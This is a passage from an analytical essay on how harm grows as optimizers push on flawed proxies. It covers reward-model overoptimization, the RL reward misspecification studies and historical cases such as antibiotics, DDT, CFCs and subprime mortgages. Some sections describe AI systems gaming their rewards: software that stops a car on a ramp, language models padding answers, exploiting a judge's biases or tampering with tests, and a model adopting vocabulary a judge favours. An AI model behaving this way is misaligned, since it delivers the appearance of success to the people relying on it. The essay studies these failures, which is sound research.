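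The effect of the amount of human feedback also depends on the axis. Gao's team found that more data improved gold scores, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a straight line against the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line against M itself.

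One of the paper's figures plots this fitted curve twice, as a straight line against the square root of log M and as a steep rise that quickly levels off against M. A developer who goes from 600 comparisons to 300,000 moves only from 2.5 to 3.6 on the square-root scale. The exact form is less certain than the fit suggests, because log M without the square root fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%, though it fit measurably worse for the two larger ones.

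Aouad and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the gain can't exceed a constant times the square root of either KL divergence or roughly log M, whichever is smaller. This bound explains why true reward first rises in line with d and why limited data cap it. It does not explain why reward falls afterwards, and they did not estimate α and β again. The proof suggests that a developer should let KL divergence grow with log M. For best-of-n, the number of draws can then grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, even though the limit on KL divergence grows only logarithmically.

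### Sudden drops in simulated tasks

The drops that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* look much more sudden. They used reinforcement learning to train software in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks. Their main measure of optimization pressure was the number of parameters in the trained network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

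| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Does true reward fall as networks grow? | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | covers speed only near a merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | too small a penalty for harm to health | no | no |
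| COVID-19 | leaves out political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | covers health risk but not the cost of treatment | yes | no |

Pan and colleagues call the four sudden drops "phase transitions", and report that the software's behaviour typically changed qualitatively at the same point. The clearest example is the traffic task, which uses average speed as a proxy for commuting time. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp. This raises average speed because most of the cars are already on the highway, but average commuting time gets much worse because the passengers on the ramp never reach their destinations.

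A change of strategy like this can produce a real jump. Suppose merging gives an average speed of 50 km/h whatever the network's size, while stopping on the ramp gives 40 + s, where s grows smoothly with network size. An optimizer that always picks the faster strategy merges until s reaches 10, then switches to stopping on the ramp. At the switch, average speed (the proxy) changes continuously but commuting time jumps, and stretching the network-size axis can't remove that jump. In the experiments, unlike in this example, the proxy also rose rapidly at the transitions.

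However, average harm doesn't always jump when a new strategy appears. In the best-of-n example, a harmful response is completely different from a harmless one, yet the chance of returning a harmful one rises smoothly with each extra draw. An optimizer that chooses at random among good-scoring strategies could likewise shift gradually from merging to stopping.

The COVID-19 drop may be of this smoother kind. Pan and colleagues found that a larger network tightened social distancing rules earlier than a smaller one, before intensive care units began to fill. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but it would be politically damaging because the public would face strict rules without seeing a reason for them. Timing can vary gradually, so networks of intermediate size might have acted at intermediate times. The researchers give no comparable account of what the larger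 networks did differently in the other two drops, both in traffic.

There may also have been too few networks to tell a jump from a steep slope. In a related test, on detecting harmful behaviour in the tasks where true reward fell, Pan and colleagues used between 10 and 23 networks per task, after leaving out those whose behaviour they couldn't clearly label as acceptable or problematic. If 13 networks covered a thousandfold range evenly, each would be about 1.8 times as large as the one before. A gradual decline between two neighbouring sizes would still look like a sudden drop. Testing more networks around each drop, with several training runs at every size, would show whether the decline is a jump or a steep slope.

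The drops also give no evidence of hysteresis, because they come from comparing networks of different sizes, not from reducing the optimization pressure on a network that has already changed its behaviour.

### Different kinds of pressure

Pan and colleagues repeated some of the tests with other measures of optimization pressure. In traffic, they let the software control acceleration more finely, and true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. In the COVID-19 task, they gave it better information by testing more people for infection, which tended to lower true reward slightly. In Riverraid, they trained the software for longer, and both rewards rose at first, then the true one declined.

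The Riverraid result is hard to fit to a single curve of harm against pressure. The proxy in that test put too little weight on smooth movement, and it appears to be the same one that did no damage as networks grew. Draws and KL divergence measure the same pressure in different units, since each value of one corresponds to one value of the other. But network size and training time are different kinds of pressure, and switching from one to the other can change whether true reward falls at all.

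According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), language models' failures escalate as optimization gets stronger, from padding answers to inventing plausible reasoning, then to exploiting the judge's biases, and finally to tampering with the tests. If that order is right, a curve fitted to padded answers would not predict tampering. But a developer can't tell from the order alone whether the move from one failure to the next is abrupt.

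### At most one turning point

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods. They assume that true reward has upper and lower limits, and that more optimization pressure always shifts the choice towards higher proxy scores in a regular way, as it does in best-of-n. Their theorem allows four shapes: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

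They call the peak of the third shape the "hacking threshold", but harm begins before that point. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the harm at the peak is already 1, half of the gain of 2, and it has been growing since the second draw. The peak is where further optimization starts to add more harm than gain, so proportional harm can produce a peak as long as the gain slows down.

The theorem is too broad as Khalaf and colleagues state it. Suppose a language model gives four kinds of answer. Short, correct answers make up the lowest-scoring half, padded and useless ones the next 40%, excellent ones the next 9%, and answers that trick the scorer the top 1%. If the short and excellent answers are worth 1 and the others nothing, the average true reward under best-of-n is:

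0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

True reward is 0.59 for a single draw, 0.37 for three, 0.71 for 25 and 0.37 again for 100. It falls, rises and falls again, although the example meets every condition of the theorem. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with optimization pressure.

For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if true reward has a single peak when responses are ranked by proxy score. This reasonably describes many proxies, which are informative up to a point and misleading beyond it, but someone has to check it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm uses a sample of true rewards to find the pressure at which the curve turns. In the example above, this search could settle near three draws, the worst choice below about 100.

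Even when there is at most one turning point, the shape depends on the proxy's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates this exactly for a system with five possible outputs and two proxies. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of what the system ordinarily produces. With this proxy, average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at eight draws, falls to 0.29 by 100 and ends at 0.10. The second proxy overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. With two draws, the chance of getting that output is 75%, and average true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.18. With four draws, it falls to 0.05.

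### Measuring the omitted variable itself

Most of these experiments measure true reward with a second, "gold" model that scores each answer as a whole. Gao and colleagues point out that a gold model can differ from what people want, and their set-up can't measure that difference. A falling gold score also doesn't show which variables the proxy left out, because it combines the effects of all of them into one number.

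The simulated tasks give better evidence on this question because Pan and colleagues could calculate commuting time or cost directly. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Treatment from the larger network still cost more overall, and this harm did not appear suddenly.

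Wahi reports a recent case from a working system in which an AI judge scored another model's explanations of the defects it had found. A change to the model's instructions raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Its precision in identifying defects did not change. Precision directly measures something the judge's score missed, but the case covers only two levels of optimization pressure, which is too few to show the shape of the relationship.

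### Choosing a scale

The choice of unit doesn't affect where an optimizer should stop. The peak at 147 draws is the same setting as d = 2 or a KL divergence of 4, and true reward there is 1 in each case. Relabelling the levels of pressure while keeping them in order also can't change which of two levels does more harm, or whether harm ever falls as pressure rises. Hysteresis survives too, because a lake that is clear at one inflow when inflow is rising and turbid at the same inflow when it is falling has two states there in any unit. A stretch with exactly zero harm also survives, as does a real jump, unless the new scale has a jump of its own. But a straight line, a gentle curve or a rise that looks sudden may disappear when the unit changes.

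Changing the scale of the harm is riskier, because researchers usually average over many outcomes. Suppose one level of pressure always gives a true reward of 5, while a higher level gives 0 or 12 with equal chances, for an average of 6. The higher level is better on this scale, but if the researchers take the square root of each reward before averaging, the lower level is better, with an average of 2.24 compared with 1.73. Gao's team averaged scores and Rafailov's team counted how often a summary won a comparison, so the peak could appear in different places on the two measures even for the same models.

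Decisions about how far to go next do need a particular scale, and the right one depends on the decision.

| Decision | Useful scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay for more draws | number of draws | each draw costs about the same |
| Forecasting a rare harm from its base rate | number of draws | the worst case is nearly a straight line while the harm is rare |
| Forecasting true reward a little further along one method | d | the fitted formulas use it |
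| Comparing two methods that use the same proxy | proxy score | both methods raise it directly |
| Whether to train the next larger network | logarithm of network size | developers usually increase size by multiples |

How sudden a change is matters only relative to the size of the steps an optimizer actually takes. In the first table, a developer who adds 100 draws at a time never raises the chance of a harmful response by more than one percentage point per step, and can stop at any point. A developer who multiplies the draws by ten raises it from 9.5% to 63% in one step. Similarly, a developer who makes each network ten times as large as the last may suddenly find that the new one leaves its car on the ramp. The developer didn't train networks of intermediate size, which might have given some warning.

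## What the historical cases show

A developer can train more networks at intermediate levels of optimization pressure, but people who study past harm have only the levels that someone happened to apply. A historical case can show how harm grows with pressure only if the optimizer had an explicit target and met it, somebody measured a variable that the target left out, and they measured it at three or more levels of pressure.

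Many well-known examples can't show what happens when an optimizer meets its target, because the optimizer never met it. In 1935 Australian sugar growers released cane toads to eat the beetles in their crop. The toads spread and poisoned native predators, but they never controlled the beetles.

Famous disasters also over-represent abrupt harm, because a sudden collapse is more likely to make news than a slow decline. Suppose that of 100 projects with side effects, 80 cause gradual harm and 20 cause abrupt harm. If half of the abrupt cases but only one in 20 of the gradual ones become famous, the famous cases will include ten abrupt and four gradual ones. Someone who knew only these cases would conclude that 71% of side effects are abrupt, when the true figure is 20%. The test introduces the opposite bias, because it excludes any system that collapsed at the first push.

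The five cases below meet the conditions at least roughly. In each, the shape is in dispute or changes with the level of description.

### Antibiotics and resistance

Doctors prescribe antibiotics to cure infections, and the drugs usually work. That goal omits resistance, which grows because each course of treatment kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones behind. Researchers measure antibiotic use in defined daily doses, a standard adult dose for each drug.

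The evidence for a steady relation comes mainly from comparing countries. *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Resistance in Europe* (van de Sande-Bruinsma, Grundmann and colleagues, 2008) compared 17 European countries and found that penicillin use explained 61% of the variation in penicillin resistance among pneumococci, bacteria that cause pneumonia. Use of fluoroquinolones, another group of antibiotics, explained 36% of the variation in fluoroquinolone resistance in the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

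These relations are straight lines only on a log-odds scale. The researchers fitted a line to ln(R/(1 − R)), where R is the share of bacteria that are resistant, so R itself follows an S-curve. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance in bacteria from humans and food‐producing animals*, a joint report by European agencies, fits a similar model to 28 countries and gives an odds ratio of 1.27 for aminopenicillins and *E. coli* in 2019. If each extra daily dose per 1,000 people multiplies the odds of resistance by 1.27, a country that starts at 5% resistance reaches 15% after five extra doses, 36% after ten, 65% after 15 and 86% after 20.

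Comparisons within the United States found much weaker relations. *The distribution of antibiotic use and its association with antibiotic resistance* (Olesen, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) examined 72 combinations of bacterium and drug across the states. The correlations between use and resistance ranged from −0.32 to 0.64, with a median of 0.21. The study found no relation for pneumococci and the group of drugs that includes penicillin, while an earlier European study had found a correlation of 0.84. Olesen and colleagues suggest that use of these drugs varied too little between American states to reveal a relation, since it varied about twofold between states and fourfold between European countries.

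Hospital records show a threshold pattern instead. In *A non-linear time-series analysis approach to identify thresholds* (2019), José-María López-Lozano and colleagues tracked antibiotic use and resistant infections in five European populations. In each, they found a minimum level of use above which resistant infections increased. They argue that hospitals could use these thresholds as prescribing limits, but say the thresholds must first be tested by restricting the drugs. The five sites were a purposive sample, according to *On the threshold of controlling AMR*, their own account of the project, so the study can't show how common such thresholds are.

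Later studies applied similar methods to single hospitals. *Identification of thresholds in relationships between specific antibiotic use and carbapenem-resistant Acinetobacter* (Hayajneh, Al-Azzam and colleagues) analysed 72 months of data from a Jordanian hospital and put the thresholds at 8 daily doses per 100 occupied bed-days for third-generation cephalosporins and 10 for carbapenems. Use exceeded these levels in only about 15 and 18 months respectively, so the evidence for a rise beyond each threshold comes from few readings. The researchers also searched over several drugs, delays and break positions, which makes a good fit by chance more likely.

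The thresholds are imprecise even where more data exist. In an English hospital, fluoroquinolone use ranged from 37.4 to 123.0 daily doses per 1,000 bed-days over seven years. *A Threshold Logistic Modelling Approach for Identifying Thresholds* (Aldeyab, Bond and colleagues, 2022) estimated a threshold of 56.0 daily doses per 1,000 bed-days for MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many common antibiotics, with a 95% range from 37.4 to 75.2. That range includes the lowest use recorded, so the data are compatible with harm that begins there.

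The estimated threshold also depends on how researchers define the harm. In *Identifying Antibiotic Use Targets for the Management of Antibiotic Resistance* (Aldeyab, Bond and colleagues, 2022), the same team studied resistant *E. coli* in the same hospital. The fluoroquinolone threshold was 71.0 when they modelled cases per bed-day, but 61.1 when they modelled whether a month's rate was high by historical standards.

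Al-Hashimy, Conway and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Targets for Antibiotic Use for the Management of Carbapenem-Resistant Acinetobacter baumannii*, studied one kind of bacterium in six Omani hospitals and found different thresholds, often for different drugs. They conclude that limits should be set separately for each hospital, but warn against assuming that all use below a threshold is safe. Real thresholds may well differ between hospitals, but a search that picked up noise would also find a different threshold in each one.

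The comparisons between countries and the hospital thresholds may still describe the same process. A resistance gene protects bacteria from a drug but often slows their growth, which biologists call its fitness cost. In the simplest model that Emons, Blanquart and Lehtinen (2025) discuss in *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in Europe, 1998–2019*, resistance gains an advantage u from drug use and pays a cost c. After t years:

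ln(R/(1 − R)) = ln(R₀/(1 − R₀)) + (u − c)·t

Suppose that in four countries the starting share of resistant bacteria, R₀, is 10%. Resistance carries a disadvantage of 0.10 per year in all four, and an advantage, u, of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 respectively. After 20 years their resistance is 4%, 10%, 23% and 45%. A researcher who compares the countries at that date finds that the log-odds of resistance rise in a straight line with u, while one who follows each country over time finds a threshold, because resistance rises only where u is above 0.10.

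This model predicts that resistance will eventually reach 100% wherever u exceeds c. *Lack of Association between Antimicrobial Consumption and Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a similar pattern in the bacterium that causes syphilis. Once a population's use of macrolides reaches about 700 daily doses per 1,000 people per year, resistance rises quickly from below 10% to above 90%.

Most European data look different. Emons and colleagues examined 887 combinations of bacterium, drug and country, and classed 37% as stable and another 21% as levelling off after a rise. Resistance tended to level off at a higher percentage in countries that used more of the drug, but the average correlation was only 0.33. So something besides drug use must hold resistance at intermediate levels, and researchers don't agree on what it is.

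Cutting antibiotic use has reduced resistance in some cases but not in others. Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, recounts that Finland roughly halved its use of macrolides in the early 1990s, and resistance in one group of streptococci fell from 19% to 8.6% between 1993 and 1996. After Denmark banned avoparcin in farm animals in 1995, resistance in bacteria from chickens fell from about 75% to below 5%. But when British doctors cut sulfonamide prescriptions by 98% during the 1990s, resistance in *E. coli* did not fall. In Finland, trimethoprim resistance kept rising even after doctors stopped using the drug. *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element* attributes this rise to the resistance gene's position on a piece of DNA that could settle permanently in the bacterial chromosome.

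Fitness cost may explain some of these differences. If the cost, c, is zero, any drug use increases resistance, so there is no threshold, and resistance stays where it is after the drug is stopped. The harm lasts because nothing lowers resistance, but this isn't a tipping point, since no feedback keeps resistance high. The number of successes and failures isn't evidence of which outcome is more common, because Pennings set out to collect successes and notes that researchers may not publish failures.

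### Nitrogen fertilizer and nitrous oxide

Farmers apply nitrogen to raise yields. Soil microbes turn some of it into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 270 times as potent as carbon dioxide per kilogram over a century. Experimenters can give neighbouring plots different doses, so they can control optimization pressure better here than in the comparisons between countries.

For decades, national inventories of greenhouse gases have mostly assumed the proportional pattern, in which a fixed share of the nitrogen in fertilizer becomes nitrous oxide. Shcherbak, Millar and Robertson (2014) tested this in *Global metaanalysis of the nonlinear response of soil nitrous oxide (N₂O) emissions to fertilizer nitrogen*. They combined 78 studies covering 233 site-years, using only experiments with at least three nitrogen levels. Emissions rose faster than the dose for synthetic fertilizers and for most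 crop types.

On their average curve, the share of fertilizer nitrogen lost as nitrous oxide starts at roughly 0.65% and rises by nearly 0.2 percentage points for every 100 kilograms applied per hectare. Fertilizer therefore adds about 0.8 kilograms of nitrous oxide nitrogen per hectare at 100 kilograms, 2.0 at 200 and 3.6 at 300. The third 100 kilograms causes about twice the emissions of the first.

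A likely reason is that crops compete with microbes for the nitrogen. While the crop is short of nitrogen, its roots take up most of what the farmer adds. Once the crop has enough, the surplus stays in the soil for the microbes. The crop's uptake acts as a buffer, so individual fields might show a threshold. McSwiney and Robertson (2005) reported one in *Nonlinear response of N₂O flux to incremental fertilizer addition in a continuous maize cropping system*. They gave plots in Michigan nine levels of nitrogen, from 0 to 292 kilograms per hectare. Emissions stayed at around 20 grams of nitrogen per hectare per day up to 101 kilograms, the dose at which yields peaked, and more than doubled beyond it.

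*Nonlinear nitrous oxide (N₂O) response to nitrogen fertilizer in on-farm corn crops of the US Midwest* (Hoben et al., 2011) instead reports a smooth curve on five commercial farms in the same state. Emissions were 43% higher at 180 kilograms of nitrogen than at the recommended 135, and 115% higher at 225. The second extra 45 kilograms therefore added more than the first, 72 percentage points compared with 43.

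The curve for many sites may be smooth because it averages over fields with different thresholds, as with the hospital departments. The average curve from the 78 studies contains a squared term. Evenly spread thresholds would produce that term, but fields that each followed a gentle curve would give the same average.

The corner in the curve reappears if we measure pressure by the nitrogen surplus, which is the amount applied minus the amount in the crop above ground. Van Groenigen and colleagues (2010) did this in *Towards an agronomic assessment of N₂O emissions*. They found that emissions per unit of nitrogen taken up by the crop stayed low and steady while there was no surplus, and roughly tripled by a surplus of 90 kilograms per hectare.

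The shape of the emissions curve determines whether moving nitrogen from a heavily fertilized field to a poor one lowers total emissions, just as the shape matters when hospital departments share patients. If emissions rise faster as more nitrogen is added, moving it lowers the total and probably raises total yield as well. Gerber and colleagues (2016) used an accelerating curve to estimate each country's emissions in *Spatially explicit estimates of N₂O emissions from croplands*. Their estimates were 20% to 40% lower than those from the proportional method across sub-Saharan Africa and eastern Europe, and up to 120% higher in some western European countries.

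When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change refined its guidelines in 2019, it nevertheless kept a constant default, which assumes that 1% of the nitrogen added to soil is emitted as nitrous oxide. It added separate values for synthetic fertilizer of 1.6% in wet climates and 0.5% in dry ones. Climate can therefore matter more than whether emissions rise in proportion to nitrogen, and many countries lack the data to use a curve.

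These experiments compare different plots and don't usually lower the dose on a plot that has had too much. If a farmer did lower it, emissions should fall within a few seasons as the leftover nitrogen runs out. But the gas already in the air lasts for more than a century, so the warming would take much longer to reverse.

### DDT, eggshells and bird populations

After 1945, farmers and public health workers sprayed the insecticide DDT because it killed insects cheaply and did little immediate harm to people. DDT breaks down in the environment into DDE, which accumulates in fat and becomes more concentrated at each step of the food chain. Birds of prey and fish-eating birds therefore received the highest doses.

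DDE makes some birds of prey lay eggs with thinner shells. *Decrease in eggshell weight in certain birds of prey* (Ratcliffe, 1967) reported that peregrine falcon eggshells in British collections had become about a fifth lighter, beginning around 1947. Feeding experiments then showed that DDE was a cause. In *DDE-induced eggshell-thinning in the American kestrel*, Lincer (1975) fed captive kestrels DDE at several doses and found that their eggshells thinned as DDE residues rose, in much the same way as those of wild kestrels.

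*Logarithmic relationship of DDE residues to eggshell thinning* (Blus and colleagues, 1972), a study of brown pelicans, reports that shells thin in proportion to the logarithm of the residue, so each doubling of the residue thins the shell by the same amount. If that amount were 4 percentage points, going from 1 to 2 parts per million would do as much damage as going from 8 to 16. Each additional part per million would therefore do less damage than the one before, and the harm would rise steeply at first and then flatten.

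Populations appeared to respond differently. In *DDE contamination in peregrines and American kestrels and its effect on reproduction*, Peakall and Kiff (1988) compared peregrine populations and found that none whose eggshells had thinned by more than about 17% on average had kept its numbers stable. This looks like a threshold, and may partly be one, since a shell can lose some thickness before the weight of an incubating parent breaks it.

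A population can also start to decline at a particular level of thinning when no bird has a threshold. Suppose 10% of adults die each year, and each pair in a clean environment raises 0.3 young a year that survive to breed. The population then grows by 5% a year. If every percentage point of thinning costs each pair 0.006 of those young, growth changes as follows:

| Shell thinning | Surviving young per pair | Population growth per year |
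|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | +5% |
| 10% | 0.24 | +2% |
| 16.7% | 0.20 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.18 | −1% |
| 30% | 0.12 | −4% |

The population's growth rate falls linearly as thinning increases, but the population shrinks only once thinning passes 16.7%, where births no longer make up for deaths. The change would look even sharper in a count of occupied nests, because a healthy population has spare adults without territories. These adults replace breeders that die, so the number of occupied nests can stay the same while the reserve shrinks.

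The main rival explanation for the decline in Britain is that a different group of pesticides caused it. In the mid-1950s, farmers began to treat seeds with dieldrin and related chemicals, which killed adult birds outright. Peregrine eggshells had been thin since about 1947, but the population crashed only after dieldrin arrived. It began to recover after dieldrin was restricted in the 1960s, while farmers were still using DDT. This timing suggests that dieldrin caused most of the British decline. If so, the sudden crash had more to do with the arrival of a new pesticide than with the effects of DDT crossing a threshold.

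The evidence against DDT is stronger for the brown pelicans of southern California, where a factory near Los Angeles discharged DDT waste into the sewers. In 1970 the colony on Anacapa Island raised one chick from 552 nesting attempts. After the discharges stopped, breeding improved quickly, and by 1974 pelicans in the region were raising almost one chick per nest. Their main food, anchovies, had also become more plentiful, so the lower DDT residues may not explain all of the improvement. But such a fast recovery is evidence against a tipping point at the levels these pelicans experienced.

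### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. Around 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors looked for a replacement that wouldn't burn, poison people or break down. They chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which met all three requirements extremely well. But because CFCs were so stable, they lasted long enough in the lower atmosphere to drift up into the stratosphere, where they damaged the ozone layer.

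Molina and Rowland (1974) explained the danger in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. Ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart high in the stratosphere and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. Models now included the variable that Midgley's team had left out, but the projected threat shrank as the chemistry in the models improved. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences projected that continued emissions would eventually reduce global ozone by about 16%. Its 1984 report lowered that projection to between 2% and 4%.

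*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) showed that October ozone at the British station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s, a decline no model had predicted.

The models included the right gases but left out a set of reactions. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds that don't attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The models covered only reactions between gases, and as gases these two hardly react with each other. Solomon and colleagues (1986) proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that the two react with each other on the surfaces of clouds that form in the polar winter below about −78 °C. This releases chlorine gas, which sunlight splits in spring into atoms that destroy ozone. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found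 high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low. This largely ruled out rival explanations based on winds or the sun.

The chemistry also suggests that ozone loss rises faster than the amount of chlorine. In the main reaction cycle, two chlorine monoxide molecules have to react with each other, so ozone is lost at a rate roughly proportional to the square of their concentration. Suppose one unit of chlorine destroys 6% of the ozone in a layer during a season. Two units would destroy about 25%, three about 56% and four all of it. A fifth unit would have no ozone left to destroy. In the actual ozone hole, loss is close to complete between heights of about 14 and 20 kilometres.

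On this account, the harm accelerates and then levels off, without a jump. The October record looks abrupt partly because chlorine was rising quickly. The system does have a threshold, but it is in temperature, which CFC makers did not control. The Arctic has similar amounts of chlorine but loses much less ozone in most years because its winters are warmer.

For the forecasters, this was an extremal failure of the kind that Manheim and Garrabrant call a change of regime. The forecasters' models worked tolerably well in the mild conditions for which they had data. More precise measurements over Europe or North America would not have revealed reactions that depend on polar clouds.

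The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments reduced the pressure on the ozone layer by phasing out CFCs. Solomon and colleagues reported in *Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer* (2016) that the September ozone hole had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometres since 2000, and attributed at least half of this to falling chlorine. In its 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Chlorine falls slowly after production ends because some CFCs last for about a century, so the delay isn't evidence of hysteresis.

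### Mortgages sold on to investors

In the last case, a proxy stopped working because people were optimizing it. A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults. During the 1990s and 2000s, US lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit records, to be packaged into securities. That share rose from about half in 2001 to about 80% in 2006, according to the trade publisher Inside Mortgage Finance.

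Investors judged the loans by a proxy made up of a few reported numbers, mainly the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. The omitted variable was information that a lender could learn but didn't report, such as whether the borrower was likely to keep a job.

In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied how lenders set interest rates on loans made between 1997 and 2006. The numbers reported to investors explained less than a tenth of the differences in rates among the earliest loans, but almost half by 2006. Lenders had apparently stopped basing rates on information that investors couldn't see.

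The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from the years when securitization was low and used it to predict later defaults. The model predicted too few, and its errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest for borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most, such as those with little documentation of their income.

The pattern depends on whether one looks at a single lender or the whole market. Suppose checking an applicant costs a lender $200 and saves $1,000 in expected losses if the lender keeps the loan. For a lender that sells a share s of its loans, the check saves only $1,000 × (1 − s), so the lender checks every applicant until s reaches 80%, and then checks nobody. If the cost of checking varies evenly between lenders from $0 to $1,000, then when lenders sell a share s of their loans, a share s of lenders have stopped checking. Unchecked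 loans therefore increase in proportion to securitization, even though each lender stops abruptly. The same may have happened with Pandora's listeners.

The data can't show which of these happened, because there are only ten yearly cohorts and securitization rose together with house prices for most of the period. House prices are the main rival explanation. While they were rising, a borrower who couldn't pay could sell the house and clear the debt, but once they fell, the same borrower defaulted. A model fitted while prices were rising would therefore underestimate defaults after they fell, even if lenders had checked every borrower. House prices less easily explain why the reported numbers came to account for more of the interest rate.

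To separate the two explanations, Keys and colleagues (2010) compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620 in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* Loans just above 620 were easier to sell. They should have defaulted slightly less often, but among loans with little documentation they defaulted 10% to 25% more. In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute that ease of sale explains the difference. They argue that lenders had adopted 620 as a rule for their own checks, and found that defaults jumped there even where the chance of selling a loan did not.

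Together, the studies make it likely that the default models failed partly because the link between reported numbers and risk had changed. This is the extremal pattern, though Manheim and Garrabrant would also call it adversarial, since the lenders were responding to the proxy. Nobody tested whether the change could be reversed. The market for new subprime securities collapsed in 2007, and most subprime lending disappeared with it.

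### Twelve cases side by side

The table adds the seven cases from earlier sections, some of which don't fully meet the conditions. The medical trials each had only two levels of pressure, and in the German hospitals demand for beds determined the pressure.

| Case | Target | Omitted variable | Levels of pressure observed | Best-supported shape | Main rival reading | Reversal tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
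| Dairy breeding | milk yield | fertility and health | many generations | proportional within a generation | the slope drifts as genes change | partly; trends improved under a new index |
| Pandora | advertising revenue | hours of listening | nine schedules and a control | proportional from 2.7 to 5.0 ads per hour | a bend outside that range | no |
| German hospitals | full use of beds | deaths | continuous range of occupancy | threshold near 92.5% | sicker patients, or a smooth curve | no |
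| Lakes | crop yield; none in the bass experiment | clear water; food web | full range in the model; one rise in bass | undecided; tipping point in the model | steep but reversible change | not in the bass experiment |
| Northern cod | yearly catch | size of the stock | decades of varying catches | undecided | cold water and scarce prey | partly; other conditions also changed |
| Haemoglobin | haemoglobin level | strokes and heart disease | two per trial | undecided | harm from the drug dose | no |
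| Glucose | glycated haemoglobin | deaths | two per trial | undecided | harm from aggressive treatment | partly |
| Antibiotics | cured infections | resistance | many countries and months | S-curve between countries | thresholds in each hospital | yes, with mixed results |
| Nitrogen fertilizer | crop yield | nitrous oxide | three or more doses per site | smooth acceleration | separate thresholds in each field | rarely on the same plot |
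| DDT | dead insects | eggshells and bird numbers | several doses and a range of residues | gradual for shells, threshold for populations | dieldrin poisoned the adults | yes; birds recovered |
| CFCs | safe, stable refrigerant | ozone | decades of rising chlorine | acceleration, then saturation | a sharp threshold in chlorine | under way |
| Mortgages | good reported numbers | unreported risk of default | ten yearly cohorts | extremal | falling house prices | no |

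Two of the 12 cases are best described as proportional, one as a threshold and one as extremal. DDT combines a gradual response with a threshold. Three others follow smooth curves that match none of the four patterns, and the remaining four are undecided. No tipping point has been established outside a model, though the lakes and the cod remain candidates.

We can learn almost nothing from these counts about how common each shape is. The 12 cases are not a random sample. Five are included because their shape is disputed or changes with the level of description, and most of the others because they illustrate a particular pattern. Even if the sample were random and every case were decided, tipping points could still make up as much as about 22% of all cases, at 95% confidence, despite the count of zero here.
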